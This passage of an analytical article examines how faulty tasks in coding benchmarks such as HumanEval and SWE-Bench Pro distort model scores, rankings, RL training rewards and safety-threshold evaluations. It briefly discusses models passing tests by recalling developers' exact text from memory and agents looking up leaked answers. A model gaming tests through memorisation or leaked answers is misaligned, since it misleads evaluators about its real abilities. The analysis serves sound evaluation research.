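Liu and colleagues also found that the top ten submissions all solved the same 285 tasks and failed the same 51, so only the other 164 distinguish them. They doubt that faults explain the shared failures, because annotators had rated those tasks as harder than the rest. But Aggarwal and Hu's detector flagged harder tasks more often, so the ratings don't show whether faults caused the failures. The detector also flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 submissions had solved.

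### Why a drop after repair can mislead

Scores changed much more when Koohestani and colleagues revised HumanEval by hand. They corrected faulty reference solutions, clarified the problem texts and increased the number of assertions from 1,325 to 2,551. On the new version, HumanEvalNext, the pass rates of ten older open models fell by a mean of 31.2 points and a median of 26.0.

CodeQwen1.5's score fell from 87.2% to 11.0%, and the average drop among the other models was 26.2 points. CodeQwen1.5 also fell from second place to ninth, and Nxcode-CQ fell from first to fourth. Koohestani and colleagues suggest that leaked data or other problems in the original may have helped such models.

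However, the handmade revision also made the problems harder on purpose, so the 31-point drop doesn't measure how faulty HumanEval was. OpenAI's o3-mini produced another revision automatically, which two reviewers slightly preferred to the handmade one. On that version the average drop was 48.4 points, 17 points larger. Since the reviewers considered the two revisions similar in quality, the gap probably reflects their difficulty more than the faults they removed.

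### Repairs, blocked leaks and newer models

The best reported score on SWE-Bench Pro was 80.3% in July 2026. On the repaired version that Dan and colleagues released in October, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%. The whole difference can't be attributed to the repairs, because the October test also used newer models, left out 89 discarded tasks and stopped agents from looking up answers.

Blocking leaks lowers scores. In SWE-Bench Pro Verified, the separate repair, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes. The net loss is 171 tasks, or 23 percentage points if the comparison covered all 731 tasks.

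Repairing tasks pushes scores up, partly because a repaired verifier can grade the same patch differently. In an example from Dan and colleagues, the old verifier couldn't apply the hidden tests if the agent had edited a file that those tests replace. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 failed 44 runs for this reason, and the repaired verifier eliminated these failures.

Repairing a task's instructions changes what the agent builds. Of 27 tasks repaired this way, every agent setup had failed 18 before the repairs. Afterward, all the leading systems solved 15 of those 18. This suggests that missing information had caused many of the failures, though newer models may have contributed to the improvement. Evaluators could isolate the effect of the repairs by running one model on the old and new versions of the same tasks, with the same network restrictions.

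The table gives some of the scores on the repaired benchmark. The Hard split consists of 51 of its 642 tasks.

| Model | All tasks | 95% interval | Hard split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 98.4–99.8% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 98.0–99.6% | 92.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 95.2–98.0% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 92.9–96.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.2% | 91.4–94.9% | 88.2% |
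| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.2% | 84.4–89.6% | 52.9% |

Even with repaired tasks, the ranking depends on the mix of tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash is slightly ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 on the full set but almost 30 points behind on the Hard split. GPT-6 Astra solves 46 of the 51 Hard tasks and Gemini solves 30, but the two are practically tied on the other 591.

The Hard split may exaggerate some of these gaps. It consists of tasks that at least two of five model families had failed, so a family whose failures helped select the tasks will tend to score worse on them. The split is also small enough that Gemini's 58.8% is consistent with a true rate from about 45% to 71%.

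The intervals don't cover memorisation either, and Dan and colleagues point out that the fixes were public before the developers trained these models.

### Training on faulty tasks

Developers also use such tasks to train coding agents, using the verifier's result as the reward. A faulty test then affects what the model learns as well as its score. Zhang and colleagues audited the SWE-Gym training tasks and measured this effect by training Qwen3.5-9B, a small Alibaba model, on different sets of 512 tasks. The original and cleaned sets were equally difficult for the untrained model.

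| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro V2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, with never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Cleaned | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Cleaned, with stronger tests | 62.6% | 57.3% |

Models trained on cleaned tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on the two benchmarks than models trained on the original tasks. Each figure is an average of three runs, and individual runs overlap on each benchmark. Averaged over both benchmarks, however, every model trained on cleaned tasks gained more than every model trained on the originals.

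Replacing the tasks that the untrained model never solved takes less work than an audit, but it didn't help on average, even though 74% of those tasks had tests that rejected correct fixes. The training method has the model attempt each task eight times and learns from the differences in reward between attempts, so it learns nothing when all eight fail. Faulty tasks that the untrained model had never solved made up 11.1% of the groups of attempts in training but only 0.9% of the groups with any difference in reward.

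The harmful tasks are those that the model sometimes solves. Faulty tasks of this kind made up 16.6% of the original set and 19.5% of the groups from which the model could learn. One task, from the data-analysis library pandas, requires a warning but doesn't specify its wording, while the hidden test checks for the developers' exact sentence. In one group, all eight attempts added a warning. The two that reproduced the sentence passed, and four others failed only that test. The reward therefore favoured matching the developers' text, which is the kind of detail a model can recall from memory to pass a benchmark's over-strict tests.

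The cleaned set had another advantage, because the model could eventually learn to solve its hardest tasks. The experiment can't separate this benefit from that of removing misleading rewards.

Wrongly accepted patches had no clear effect on scores. At least 26% of the patches that passed the cleaned tasks' tests were wrong, and the stronger tests caught about a quarter of such patches. Adding those tests to the training set didn't detectably change the scores. But the benchmarks in the final comparison also accept some wrong patches, so they can't show whether the model learned to write fewer of them. All of these results come from one small model and one training method.

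### Large gaps and narrow margins

Faults matter least when models attempt the same items and the gap between them is large. If 20% of the items are faulty, they can add at most 20 points to one model's lead, so a model with a larger lead must also be ahead on the valid items. Smaller leads are often real too, like the 7.2 points between first and tenth place on AutoCodeBench.

When faults affect all the models similarly, absolute scores change more than rankings do. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) corrected wrong labels in ImageNet-Hard, a test of image recognition. The best of 103 models rose from 62.5% to 70.5%, but about 95% of model pairs kept their order (Kendall's tau of 0.90). *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that translation errors lowered scores but barely changed the ranking. This evidence is weaker because the paper used a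 statistical model to predict what scores would be without the errors, instead of rerunning the tests on corrected translations.

Faults matter more when a benchmark is near saturation. Claude Opus 5 failed four tasks on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, and Fable 5.1 failed about six, so two remaining faults could account for the difference.

The remaining faults matter most when a decision depends on a fixed threshold, because an error shared by all models doesn't cancel out. In safety tests, over-strict items are particularly dangerous because they can hide an ability that calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

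The February 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the report on the model's abilities and risks, includes a result close enough to a threshold that one faulty task could have changed the outcome. Anthropic tested whether the model could do software work that takes an engineer hours, using the 45 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that annotators expected to take more than an hour. The threshold was half of them, or 22.5, averaged over ten trials, and the model solved 21.7. If the test for one task had always rejected the model's correct solution, that fault alone would have kept the model below the threshold. Anthropic didn't rely on this evaluation alone and already had the safeguards for the next level of its policy in place.

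Aggarwal and Hu's detector flagged 26 of the benchmark's 45 longest tasks. The top 30 submissions passed 16% of those 26 on average. A model that matched that rate and solved all 19 other tasks would average 19 + 0.16 × 26 = 23.2 tasks, just over half of the 45. If the flags are right, a model without special knowledge of the tests would need to solve almost all of the 19 unflagged tasks to cross a threshold set at half.
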